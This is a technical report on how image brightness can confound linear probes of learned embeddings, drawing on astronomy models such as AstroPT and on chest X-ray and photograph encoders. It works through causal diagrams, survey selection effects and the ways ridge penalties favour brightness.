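# Image brightness as a confounder in linear probes, and how to erase it from learned representations

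## Brightness, embeddings and linear probes

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier fitted to the internal vectors of a trained model to test whether they contain some quantity. Researchers apply probes to models of text, speech and images. In image models, many quantities of interest correlate with the brightness of the image, which is often easy to extract from the vectors, so a probe can predict such a quantity fairly well by reading only brightness. One remedy is to hold brightness constant in the data. Another is concept erasure, which transforms the vectors so that a probe can no longer read a chosen property from them.

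In *What AstroPT knows about galaxies*, Duraphe, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied AstroPT, a neural network trained to reconstruct pieces of 8.7 million galaxy images, without any catalogue of physical facts. They then fitted probes for several such facts, including redshift, the fractional shift of a galaxy's light toward longer wavelengths caused by cosmic expansion. Redshift increases with distance, so astronomers use it as a proxy for it. In the largest version of the network, the redshift probe accounted for 57% of the variance in redshift among galaxies not used to fit it. The figure was 35% when the network was trained to fill in masked pieces instead of predicting the next piece.

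Distant galaxies look fainter, so a predictor that knew only how faint each galaxy was would predict its redshift to some extent. The probes recovered brightness earlier in training and more accurately than any other property, so it may account for some of the 57%. That figure does not separate the contribution of faintness from that of colour, shape or anything else, so it does not establish that the network has learned something about distance.

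A related result in the same paper gives this worry some support, although it concerns stellar mass and intrinsic luminosity rather than redshift and apparent brightness. In the smallest network that predicted the next piece, a probe for stellar mass explained 61% of the variance. Duraphe and colleagues then used a linear fit to predict each galaxy's mass from its luminosity, subtracted that prediction from the mass, and probed for the remainder. This probe explained 10% of the variance. Some of the drop is probably due to noise, because the catalogue masses are estimates and their errors make up a larger share of the remainder than of the full mass. Even so, most of the information the mass probe found was also available from luminosity.

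### From an image to an embedding

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's embedding or representation. Researchers usually freeze an encoder's weights (hold them fixed) before probing it, so that the probe measures what the encoder learned in earlier training.

Many current image encoders are vision transformers, which first cut the image into square patches. *AstroCLIP* (2023), for example, introduced a model that links galaxy images with spectra. The model takes a central crop of 144 by 144 pixels in three colour bands and cuts it into 144 patches, each 12 pixels wide. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. Further layers then mix information between patches. They output one vector per patch, but a probe needs one vector per image.

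Pooling closes that gap. The encoder may carry an extra "class token", a vector that gathers information from the whole image as it passes through the layers, or it may take a weighted average of the patch vectors with learned weights. The simplest method is a plain average. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, used it on the astronomy model AION-1 to get 768 numbers per galaxy. With K patch vectors h₁ to h_K, the embedding is

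x = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_K) / K.

Averaging the patch vectors to get x preserves information about the image's mean brightness. If some weighted sum of the entries in each patch vector gives the brightness of that patch, the same weighted sum of the entries in x gives the mean brightness of the image.

What reaches the encoder in the first place depends on how the researchers rescale the pixels. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, probed eleven families of models, most of them built for everyday photographs, and passed survey images through the function

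p′ = arcsinh(20 (p − p₁) / (p₉₉ − p₁)) / arcsinh(20),

where p is the pixel's flux and p₁ and p₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of flux. The function compresses bright galaxy centres and lifts faint outskirts: a pixel one tenth of the way from p₁ to p₉₉ comes out at about 0.39. For the present purpose the important detail is that Borrell and colleagues computed the percentiles once per survey and colour band. A faint galaxy therefore stays fainter than a bright one after rescaling. Scaling each image by its own percentiles would have removed much of that difference before the encoder saw it.

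Brightness and redshift can also vary together across an embedding space. *Optimizing Deep Learning Photometric Redshifts for the Roman Space Telescope with HST/CANDELS* (2026) presents a two-dimensional map of one network's embeddings. Galaxies of similar brightness, colour and shape lie near one another on the map, and magnitude and redshift both change smoothly across it. Redshift was one of the network's training objectives, so the map cannot show what an encoder learns without that objective.

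### Fitting and scoring a probe

For a numerical target such as redshift, the usual probe is ridge regression. It predicts ŷ = w·x + b, and the fitting procedure picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The sum is the ordinary squared error. The second term penalises large weights. Without this penalty, the weights can grow large to fit noise, because an embedding has hundreds of coordinates, many of them nearly redundant.

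Zhang and colleagues split 67,755 galaxies at random into 54,204 for fitting and 13,551 for scoring. They dropped coordinates that barely varied and rescaled the rest to zero mean and unit variance using the fitting set alone. They chose λ from 13 values between 0.1 and 100,000 by cross-validation within the fitting set, then scored the final probe on the scoring set. Borrell and colleagues instead divided their 45,000 galaxies into ten parts and scored each part with a probe fitted on the other nine.

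The score is

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the mean of the target. It is the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0. On held-out data R² can be negative, which means that guessing the mean would have done better.

For a yes-or-no target, such as the presence of a disease, the usual probe is logistic regression. It turns the same weighted sum into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and fitting picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. A common score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

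R² and AUROC depend only on the predictions and the true values. They don't measure which property of the image produced the predictions, so a confounded probe can score very well.

### Measuring brightness

Photometry is the measurement of how much light an object delivers, often through several colour filters in turn. The light arriving per unit of time and area is the flux, F. Astronomers usually report it as a magnitude,

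m = −2.5 log₁₀ F + constant.

Hogg (2022), in *Magnitudes, distance moduli, bolometric corrections, and so much more*, stresses that the logarithm is of a ratio between the detector's signal from the object and its signal from a standard star, traditionally Vega. The constant in the formula accounts for the standard star's signal. Because of the minus sign, larger magnitudes mean fainter objects, and a hundredfold drop in flux adds exactly 5 magnitudes. Since the scale is logarithmic, a probe that recovers magnitude perfectly with a weighted sum will recover flux only approximately, so an investigator has to decide whether "brightness" means magnitude or flux.

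This m is the apparent magnitude, which depends on the object itself, its distance from us and the dust in between. The absolute magnitude M describes the object's intrinsic output. Leaving aside corrections for dust and redshift, *High Redshift Long Gamma-Ray Bursts Hubble Diagram* (2020) relates the two by m = M + 5 log₁₀ d + 25, where d is the distance in megaparsecs (one megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years). Doubling the distance quarters the flux and adds about 1.5 magnitudes.

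Measurements in several bands also give colours, which are differences between magnitudes. Colours carry much of the information about redshift, because redshift moves features of a galaxy's spectrum from one filter into the next. When Zhang and colleagues gave AION-1 eight fluxes and a measure of foreground dust, but no image, a small network trained on its output predicted redshift with an R² of 0.869. Removing overall brightness from an embedding can leave colour in place, but removing every band's magnitude also removes colour, and with it much of the standard evidence for redshift.

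In a photograph, mean luminance is the average grey level of the pixels, contrast is the spread of those levels around the average, and exposure is the amount of light the camera admitted, which makes the whole image brighter or darker. *Luminance and Contrast of Images in the THINGS Database* (Harrison, 2022) analysed 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and found that luminance and contrast alone could sort the images by kind at better than chance. Brightness does not always differ between categories, however. *You won’t believe what this guy is doing with the potato* presents a set of 240 action photographs and found no meaningful difference in mean luminance between pictures of people using a suitable object and an unsuitable one, with averages of 146.1 and 145.8.

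### Artefact, consequence or evidence

From here on, x stands for the embedding, y for the target, z for brightness and ρ for the correlation between y and z in the data at hand. Astronomers usually write z for redshift, but here redshift is a target and so is written as y. Different causes can produce the same ρ. In the diagrams below, an arrow from A to B means that A influences B.

**Brightness as an artefact.** A common cause C outside the image may affect both brightness z and the target y (z ← C → y). *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) uses this graph for photographs in which hands tend to appear with ladles, although the presence of a hand doesn't cause an object to be a ladle. For brightness, C might be a hospital that treats sicker patients and sets its X-ray machine to a different exposure. Such causes may go unrecorded. *Causality matters in medical imaging*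 (2019) gives a manufacturer's proprietary image processing as an example of a variable that belongs in the diagram even if nobody can measure it.

Data collection can produce a similar correlation without a common cause when both properties affect which cases enter the sample (z → S ← y, where S is inclusion). Dey and Speagle (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Dramatically Outperform Bespoke Photometric Redshift Estimators*, note that estimators train on galaxies with precisely measured redshifts, which are disproportionately bright and easy to observe. Duraphe and colleagues attribute the correlation between redshift and stellar mass in their catalogue mainly to this kind of selection, because at great distances the survey can detect only luminous, massive galaxies.

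*Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (2020) models each feature as βz·z + βy·y + noise, where z is an artefact and y is the label. The two coefficients are the same in every dataset, but selection changes the relation between z and y. A probe that relied on z in the first dataset therefore fails in the second, even though y affects the images in the same way in both.

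**Brightness as a consequence of the target.** More distant galaxies look fainter, so redshift (y), as a proxy for distance, influences apparent brightness (z). Intrinsic luminosity (L) does too, which gives y → z ← L. The correlation between redshift and brightness is physical and would remain even with perfect data collection. Its strength still depends on the mix of luminosities in the survey, because a faint galaxy may be either far away or intrinsically dim. A probe that uses brightness to predict redshift therefore learns that mix along with the physics. The drawback of holding z fixed is that it discards part of the target's own effect on the image.

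**Brightness as legitimate evidence.** Some astronomical objects, called standard candles, have a known intrinsic output. L then no longer varies, the diagram reduces to y → z, and the magnitude formula can be solved for distance. Erasing brightness would remove the information needed to calculate that distance. Brightness can also influence the target directly, z → y, when the target is a person's judgement of the image. In the supplementary material to *Luminance contrast provides metric depth information*, Hibbard, Goutcher and colleagues report that darker points in a local region of an image tend to be farther away, and that changing luminance changes the depth people see. A probe for perceived depth should therefore respond to luminance.

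What a correction should achieve also depends on the diagram. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions that a predictor must meet if its output would stay the same when only the unwanted variable, z, changed. If the target, y, influences the input, the predictions must be independent of z among cases with the same y. If the input influences y and a common cause links y to z, the predictions must be independent of z overall. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information or leave the dependence in place. Neither of the paper's graphs has an arrow from y to z, so neither condition neatly fits galaxies that look faint because they are distant.

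A nuisance is a property that the investigator does not want the probe to rely on, so whether brightness is one depends on the question being asked and not only on which of these diagrams applies. An astronomer who wants the best distance estimate keeps brightness, but one who asks whether AstroPT represents distance over and above faintness treats it as a nuisance, even with the same images and embeddings. Veitch and colleagues call this a "problem-specific judgement", and Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reach much the same view from how researchers use the word "spurious". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is a distraction when classifying birds by their features, and the features are a distraction when classifying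 them by habitat.

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause, like C above. Machine-learning papers often use the word for any unwanted correlate. This report uses the broader sense, in which confounding is a correlation between nuisance and target that lets a probe score well on the target by using information about the nuisance.

### Decodable and used

If a probe scores well on held-out data, y is decodable, meaning that a predictor can recover it from x. The score doesn't show how the probe recovers y or whether the model itself uses y.

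*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the doubt about the probe with an example from language. Suppose a probe identifies a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so the probe may be detecting the word itself and getting the category as a by-product. Similarly, a probe for redshift may be detecting faintness, though the two are more loosely related.

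Even a probe with no confounding cannot show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this as the difference between availability and causal use. To establish use, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by altering the representation and checking whether the model's output changes. Duraphe and colleagues accept that their own probes cannot establish use.

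Decoding a property from a model may not show that the model learned anything about it in training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed pairs of random numbers through a fixed scrambling function and then through a small network with random, untrained weights. Once the network's output had about 100 coordinates, a linear probe recovered the original pair almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. But at 1,024 coordinates, the pair explained only about 20% of the output's variance in the untrained network, compared with 99% in one trained with a strong penalty on its weights. Mean luminance is a much simpler function of an image than the pair was of the scrambled input, so a probe for brightness would probably score high on an untrained encoder too.

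## Why brightness correlates with the target, and how much of it encoders keep

Brightness can correlate with a target because of the physics of light, how cases are selected, the equipment that records them, or what the images show. Several of these causes can act in the same dataset.

### Distance

Light from an object of luminosity L spreads over a sphere, so the flux at distance d is F = L / (4πd²). The earlier formula for apparent magnitude follows from this. The absolute magnitude M is what m would be at 10 parsecs, or about 33 light years, so another way to write the formula is

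m = M + 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs).

How closely m follows distance in a given sample depends on how much M varies. Let D stand for the distance term, 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs). If M and D vary independently, with variances σ_M² and σ_D², then

corr(m, D)² = σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ_M²).

For standard candles, σ_M is zero and the correlation is perfect. If luminosity and distance contribute equally to the spread in magnitude, the correlation is 0.71, and a straight-line fit on magnitude alone explains half the variance in D. Redshift rises with D but not in proportion to it, so its correlation with magnitude would differ somewhat.

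### Survey limits

A survey that records only objects brighter than a limit m_lim contains an object at distance d only if

M < m_lim − 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs).

With a limit of 20, the cutoff in M is −15 at 100 megaparsecs and −20 at 1,000 megaparsecs. The faintest objects in the survey at 1,000 megaparsecs are therefore 100 times as luminous as the faintest at 100 megaparsecs.

This changes two correlations in opposite directions. In the example where luminosity and distance contribute equally, suppose both are normally distributed and the survey misses the fainter half of the objects. Luminosity and distance are unrelated in the full population, but in the survey their correlation is about 0.47, and more luminous objects tend to be farther away. The correlation between apparent magnitude and distance falls from 0.71 to about 0.52 because the cutoff narrows the range of magnitudes. A brightness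 limit can therefore make intrinsic luminosity a stronger confounder and apparent brightness a weaker one.

Labels often add a second limit, because astronomers can classify bright objects more reliably than faint ones. In *EuclidFM*, Vojoudi Salmani, Berahman and colleagues (2026) describe a network that turns an object's catalogued fluxes into an embedding of 128 numbers. They trained a classifier on the embeddings of 9,675 labelled stars, galaxies and quasars (very luminous galactic centres powered by black holes), which were brighter than most of the catalogue. The classifier correctly classified 97.3% of the labelled objects held back for testing, but it did much worse on the wider catalogue of 90,258 objects. Of the 156 quasar candidates they could match to outside catalogues, only 21 showed evidence of an active galactic nucleus.

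Vojoudi Salmani and colleagues suggest several explanations for the drop in performance, including the labelled sample's narrow range of magnitudes, its small size and its sky coverage. Quasars also made up 28% of the labelled sample, while galaxies dominate the catalogue, and that difference alone would produce more false candidates. The drop therefore can't be attributed to brightness alone.

### Cameras and X-ray machines

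People photograph different subjects with different equipment and settings. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured this in about 40 million captioned web images whose files still contained the camera settings. The captions were grouped into 6,238 topics. Pictures of birds had a clearly different distribution of exposure times from pictures of kitchens, and pictures of weddings differed from pictures of eyewear in aperture, the size of the lens opening.

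Cramér's V measures the overall association between two categorical variables, from 0 for unrelated categories to 1 for a perfect match. In a random sample of 6.4 million images, V was 0.255 between the topic and the combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light).

In a dim kitchen, a camera in automatic mode lengthens the exposure so that the picture comes out at an ordinary brightness. The association between subject and final brightness could therefore be much weaker than the association between subject and camera settings.

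Medical images have a similar problem. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for detecting such shortcuts, cites earlier work in which the model of scanner used strongly predicted whether an image was labeled as showing a hip fracture.

Researchers have studied self-reported race in chest X-rays most closely, because models can detect it and radiologists cannot. In 2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reported AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 for image models within groups of patients with similar body-mass index. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether grey levels alone were enough. They reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to the percentage of its pixels at each grey level, which removes all anatomy. A model built from decision trees still predicted race from these percentages with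 an AUROC of 0.77. The percentages capture contrast and the whole spread of grey levels as well as the average, so average brightness alone would probably predict race less well.

Some of this may come from how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical parameters such as the viewing position contribute heavily to a model's ability to detect race. Lotter also reported that reducing the effect of these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, in which a model misses disease more often in some groups than in others.

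Sutariya and Petersen followed Lotter in keeping only frontal views. They trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it and fitted a race classifier to its embeddings, which reached an AUROC of 0.639. They then repeated the whole procedure on images in which they had evened out the grey levels within small tiles, a standard way to bring out local detail, and the AUROC was 0.642. On X-rays from a second collection, the AUROC was 0.623 without this adjustment and 0.624 with it, but cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUROC there to 0.593.

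This makes it less likely that the diagnostic network encoded race mainly through simple differences in brightness. But the evidence is limited because the method caps how much it changes each tile, so some of the original difference may remain.

### Subject matter

Some kinds of object are lighter or darker than others, so Harrison could sort photographs by kind at better than chance, even though the set as a whole had much the same distribution of luminance and contrast as natural images. *Characterising the statistical image properties of materials in the STUFF dataset* also reports better-than-chance sorting for pictures of 200 categories of material, using luminance, contrast and the amount of fine and coarse detail. In both cases there are so many categories that a very weak correlation is enough to beat chance. Random guessing among Harrison's 1,854 kinds of object would succeed about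 0.05% of the time.

In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested whether a linear probe could predict an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, from the embedding of a greyscale picture. Yellow things tend to look lighter than brown ones even in greyscale, so the probe might succeed by using brightness, even if the encoder hasn't recognised the object.

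To reduce that cue, the researchers applied histogram equalisation, which spreads each image's pixels more evenly over the available grey levels. They tested four sizes of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. Accuracy fell from 46.2–51.8% to 41.8–48.0%, a loss of about 4 or 5 percentage points for each size. Always guessing the most common colour would score about 14%, so most of the probe's success did not depend on the cues that equalisation removed.

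The loss is only a rough estimate of what brightness contributed. Equalisation distorts the image and may make the object harder to recognise, which would inflate the estimate. It also preserves which parts of the image are lighter than others, so a probe could still use the contrast between an object and its background.

### How much brightness embeddings retain

A correlation between brightness and the target can mislead a probe only if the probe can read brightness from the embedding. EuclidFM's embeddings clearly make this possible. Vojoudi Salmani and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct 20 hidden flux measurements for each object from the remaining ones. They then froze the network and fitted a linear model to its embeddings from two fields of sky to predict magnitude in the Euclid telescope's visible band. On the third field, the rank correlation between predicted and catalogued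 magnitudes was between 0.954 and 0.980, depending on which field they held out.

However, the network's input was photometry, including fluxes from the visible band. The high correlation therefore shows that the network preserved brightness in a form that a linear model could read in a new field, not that an encoder can work out brightness from an image. Rank correlation also compares only the objects' order, so the figures are not directly comparable with an R², such as the roughly 0.96 that Zhang and colleagues obtained for magnitudes decoded from AION-1.

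Brightness affects which objects lie close together in EuclidFM's embedding space too. Vojoudi Salmani and colleagues repeatedly compared one object with two others from the same field. The one closer to the first object in the embedding was also closer to it in magnitude 76.4% of the time, against 50% by chance. For signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how clearly the telescope detected the object, the figure was 74.9%. But it fell to 52.3% when they compared only objects of similar magnitude, so most of the grouping by signal-to-noise ratio was due to brightness.

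The embedding also held information that brightness could not account for. Among the 15 nearest neighbours of an object that looked like a point of light, an average of 12.4 also looked like points. Shuffling the labels among objects of similar magnitude in the same field would reduce the expected number to 4.3.

For ordinary photographs, the evidence comes mostly from deliberate edits. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) made 30 altered versions of each photograph, including a brightened one and a darkened one. They passed these through six frozen encoders and trained a small network on the embeddings to identify which alteration, if any, each image had received. It was right 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with about 3% for random guessing. These scores average over all the alterations, and SimCLR, the lowest-scoring encoder, lost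 accuracy mainly on brightening and on changes of hue and saturation.

More recent encoders are also sensitive to such edits. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of edit, including brightness and contrast changes. The embeddings were generally not robust to the edits, which also reduced accuracy on later tasks such as classification.

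An encoder could preserve evidence of an obvious edit but discard the subtler differences between unedited photographs. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested those differences more directly in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025). They collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with recorded camera settings and tried to predict the settings from the embeddings of 47 frozen encoders. The settings included exposure time (16 possible values), aperture (17) and ISO speed (16).

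Camera settings correlate with subjects, so a probe might predict the exposure from the presence of a bird. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each image, leaving a thin border from which the encoders could not identify the main object. They also balanced the number of training images across the values of each setting and made sure that no photographer's work was in both the training and test sets.

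Linear classifiers still predicted the settings well above chance. For the camera's manufacturer, where chance is 11%, every encoder trained, like CLIP, to match images with captions exceeded 20%, and some passed 30%. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that the classifiers used the subject when it was visible.

The border still has its own brightness and can include sky or an indoor wall. The probes may have relied on that, or on noise and other traces the camera leaves in the pixels. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, so it is good evidence that encoders retain information about exposure settings but only indirect evidence about brightness.

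Ramos and colleagues also showed that camera traces can affect an encoder's ordinary use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone, usually a recent one, and once with an older digital camera, then searched for the matching picture by embedding similarity. An encoder that otherwise found the match almost every time could find it less than 85% of the time when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query.

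### Training with altered brightness

Many encoders learn from images whose colour and brightness are randomly changed, a practice called augmentation. Contrastive training, which SimCLR uses, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings while keeping them apart from the embeddings of other images. If the copies differ in brightness, brightness is less reliable for identifying which copies came from the same image, so representing it is less useful for the training task.

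It usually remains a guide to some extent. Let b be the logarithm of an image's brightness, with variance σ_b² across the dataset, and suppose that each copy receives its own independent random shift with variance σ_s². The correlation between the brightness of the two copies is then

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_s²).

The brightness values of two shifted copies of the same image are positively correlated for any finite shift. Even if the shifts vary as much as brightness does across images, the correlation is 0.5, so copies of a dark image still tend to be darker than copies of a bright one.

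An encoder that ignored brightness entirely would also be unsuitable for many purposes. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that telling the time of day from a picture requires brightness, and that repeated brightness shifts eventually turn any image completely black or white. Researchers could make an encoder ignore colour entirely by converting every image to greyscale, but they seldom do.

The layer the embedding comes from also matters. SimCLR applies its training objective to the output of a small extra network, the projection head. After training, researchers normally discard the head and use the layer before it. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, found that this earlier layer contains much more information than the head's output about which alteration an image has undergone.

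Rashtchian and colleagues confirmed this with their 30 alterations. A linear probe identified the alteration 88% of the time from the earlier layer and 72% of the time from the projection head's output. A much larger, nonlinear probe reached 83% on the projection head's output, so that output still contained some information that the linear probe could not recover.

To test the effect of augmentation, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. When the encoder was trained with these changes, probes were much worse at detecting how images had been processed, for instance by compression or sharpening. Their accuracy on camera settings also tended to fall, but by less and not in every case. Stojnić and colleagues later applied the same combination to an encoder trained on labelled photographs and found that it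 became much less sensitive to both processing and camera settings. Blurring alone had little effect on its sensitivity to camera settings. Neither experiment tested random brightness changes separately, so their contribution is unknown.

Another possible remedy is to weaken the correlation in the training data. Stojnić and colleagues tried this with JPEG compression, which they could set for each image. When compression was unrelated to the images' subject, it could barely be decoded from the trained encoder's representations. When they strengthened the relation, compression became easier to decode, and so did the camera's manufacturer and aperture.

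Brightness would probably not disappear so easily, since even an untrained network is likely to pass it on. The same researchers' experiment with real camera settings is closer to the case of brightness. They trained encoders on three sets of captioned images in which the association between topic and settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. As the association grew stronger, the type of camera interfered more with finding matching pictures, but the probes' accuracy in predicting the settings showed no clear trend.

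In tests by Ramos and colleagues, self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, which learn without labels or captions and generally use strong augmentation, were among the least affected by processing and camera traces. Even so, linear classifiers predicted camera settings from their embeddings better than chance, and for some settings a self-supervised encoder gave the most accurate predictions.

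## How a brightness correlation inflates a linear probe

Suppose a target y and brightness z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.8. Encoder A turns each image into (y, z), and encoder B turns it into z alone. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates and rarely encode a single property in each, but these two cases show how much brightness can contribute to a probe's score.

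On A, a linear probe for y puts a weight of 1 on y and 0 on z, and it scores R² = 1. On B, the probe can only multiply z by some weight w. Its mean squared error is

E[(y − wz)²] = 1 − 2wρ + w²,

which is smallest when w = ρ. The error is then 1 − ρ², so R² = ρ² = 0.64.

B contains no information about y beyond brightness, yet its probe explains nearly two thirds of the variance in y. AstroPT's redshift probe explained 57% of the variance in redshift. By the same formula, faintness alone could explain that much if its correlation with redshift in that sample were about 0.75.

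With a yes-or-no target, the score can look even better. Suppose y is a diagnosis that applies to half the patients, and brightness is normally distributed within each group, with the same spread in both. If brightness and y have a correlation of 0.8, the groups' average brightness differs by 2.7 within-group standard deviations, and ranking patients by brightness alone gives an AUROC of 0.97.

Most encoders probably fall between A and B. Consider one that outputs z and a noisy copy of y, where the noise has a variance of 1. The noisy copy alone would give an R² of 0.5. The best linear prediction from both outputs is 0.26 times the noisy copy plus 0.59 times z, which raises R² to 0.74. The probe gives brightness more than twice the weight of the noisy copy because brightness improves the predictions as long as ρ stays the same.

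### When the correlation changes

Researchers usually score a probe on cases drawn at random from the same dataset they used to fit it. The correlation is then about the same in both parts, so the score can't show how much the probe depends on it. If the correlation in new data is ρ′ instead, and the means and variances stay the same, the probe on B scores

R² = 2ρρ′ − ρ².

R² reaches zero when ρ′ is 0.4, half the original correlation. If brightness and the target are unrelated in the new data, R² is −0.64. If their correlation reverses to −0.8, R² is −1.92, so the squared error is almost three times that of guessing the mean.

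| Embedding | R² at ρ′ = 0.8 | R² at ρ′ = 0 | R² at ρ′ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: y and z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy copy of y, and z | 0.74 | 0.04 | −0.65 |
| B: z only | 0.64 | −0.64 | −1.92 |

In the diagnosis example, the AUROC would fall from 0.97 to 0.5 at ρ′ = 0 and to 0.03 at ρ′ = −0.8.

Such changes don't require a strange dataset, since a survey's brightness limit alone can weaken the correlation between magnitude and distance.

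Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, deliberately changed a correlation, using texture rather than brightness as the cue. They drew handwritten digits in ten textures, one for each digit. They fitted logistic-regression probes to identify the digit from ten frozen representations, including raw pixels, two untrained networks and several pretrained encoders. In the images used for fitting, the texture matched the digit with probability p. They scored each probe on images with the same relation between texture and digit, and on images in which the texture always belonged to a different digit.

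| Texture matches digit (p) | Accuracy, same relation | Accuracy, conflicting texture | Probe picks the texture's digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (chance) | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 0.50 | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 0.75 | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 1.00 | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

As the texture became more reliable, the probes scored higher on the ordinary test and lower when the texture conflicted with the digit. Every row used the same encoders, and the probes fitted at p = 0.10 show that digit shape could be read from them. The encoders resembled A in this respect, but at p = 1 the probes behaved as though they had only B. A probe's failure when the correlation changes is therefore weak evidence that the encoder lacks the target.

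The bottom row is an extreme case because texture always matches the digit, so nothing in the fitting data favours shape over texture. The row for p = 0.75 more closely resembles an imperfect brightness correlation. In that row, the probes still identified more than a third of the conflicting digits.

Park and colleagues found the same ordering when they varied the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights and when they overlaid textures on everyday photographs. Across seven representations of the photographs, accuracy with conflicting textures was 0.569 at p = 0.10, 0.449 at p = 0.75 and 0.114 at p = 1.

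In the photograph experiments, the ordinary test did not reveal a large difference between two probes on the same vision transformer. The first, fitted with p = 0.5, scored 89.4% on the ordinary test and 72.5% with conflicting textures. The second, fitted on degraded images whose texture always matched, scored 89.1% and 3.7%. The researchers added these textures artificially, so the figures don't estimate the effect of brightness in natural images, but the same comparison would work for any cue that an experimenter can vary.

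### Why penalised probes favour brightness

Ridge regression penalises large weights, so a probe can rely on brightness even when the target can be recovered exactly from the embedding. Suppose encoder A stores y at a tenth of its size, so that the embedding is (y/10, z). A weight of 10 on the first coordinate recovers y exactly but adds a penalty of 100λ, while a weight of 0.8 on z adds only 0.64λ and explains 64% of the variance.

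With a penalty of 0.01 per case (λ = 0.01n for n cases), the fitted prediction is 0.27y + 0.58z. Its R² is 0.81 if ρ remains 0.8, but drops to 0.13 if the correlation disappears and to −0.55 if it reverses. With no penalty, the probe's R² would be 1 at all three correlations.

In general, ridge regression shrinks a probe's coefficient along each principal direction of the embedding. These are mutually uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the embedding varies along them. If the variance along one of them is s², the shrinkage factor is

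s² / (s² + λ/n).

At λ/n = 0.01, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its coefficient, and one with variance 0.01 keeps half.

Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance, as many researchers do before fitting, would fix the two-number example, but it doesn't help when a property is spread over many coordinates. If brightness accounts for a tenth of the variance in each of 768 rescaled coordinates, it contributes a variance of about 77 along one direction of the embedding, while the average direction has a total variance of 1.

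The share of variance that brightness accounts for has to be measured for each encoder. Vojoudi Salmani and colleagues' comparisons of neighbouring objects suggest that it accounts for a good deal in EuclidFM, because distances in an embedding depend mostly on its high-variance directions. A more direct test is to predict the embedding from brightness and measure the share of variance explained.

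Kutluozen and colleagues ran such reverse regressions for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. Linear probes recovered the positions from the class token of a pretrained encoder, DINOv3, with an average R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the embedding's variance. Probes on an untrained copy of the same network scored 0.33 with a fixed ridge penalty and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The researchers attribute this difference to the low variance of the untrained features.

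Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, derived the effect of the penalty. In their setting, the label depends only on a core feature, such as the boat in a photograph, and a spurious feature, such as the blue background, correlates with it. They replaced the core feature with an unrelated one and measured the remaining covariance between the prediction and the original label. With no penalty, this covariance is zero on average. It rises as the penalty grows, then falls once the penalty is large enough to shrink all predictions toward zero. Their upper bound on the covariance also increases with the variance of the spurious feature along its dominant direction.

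They proved that, under conditions that include having many more cases than coordinates, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in the range where the covariance is still rising. Cross-validation on data with the same correlation therefore doesn't protect a probe, because it tends to select a penalty at which the probe uses the spurious feature to some extent. They tested this on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks. The more evenly they spread the background's variance over its directions, the less the regression relied on the background and the worse it did on ordinary test images.

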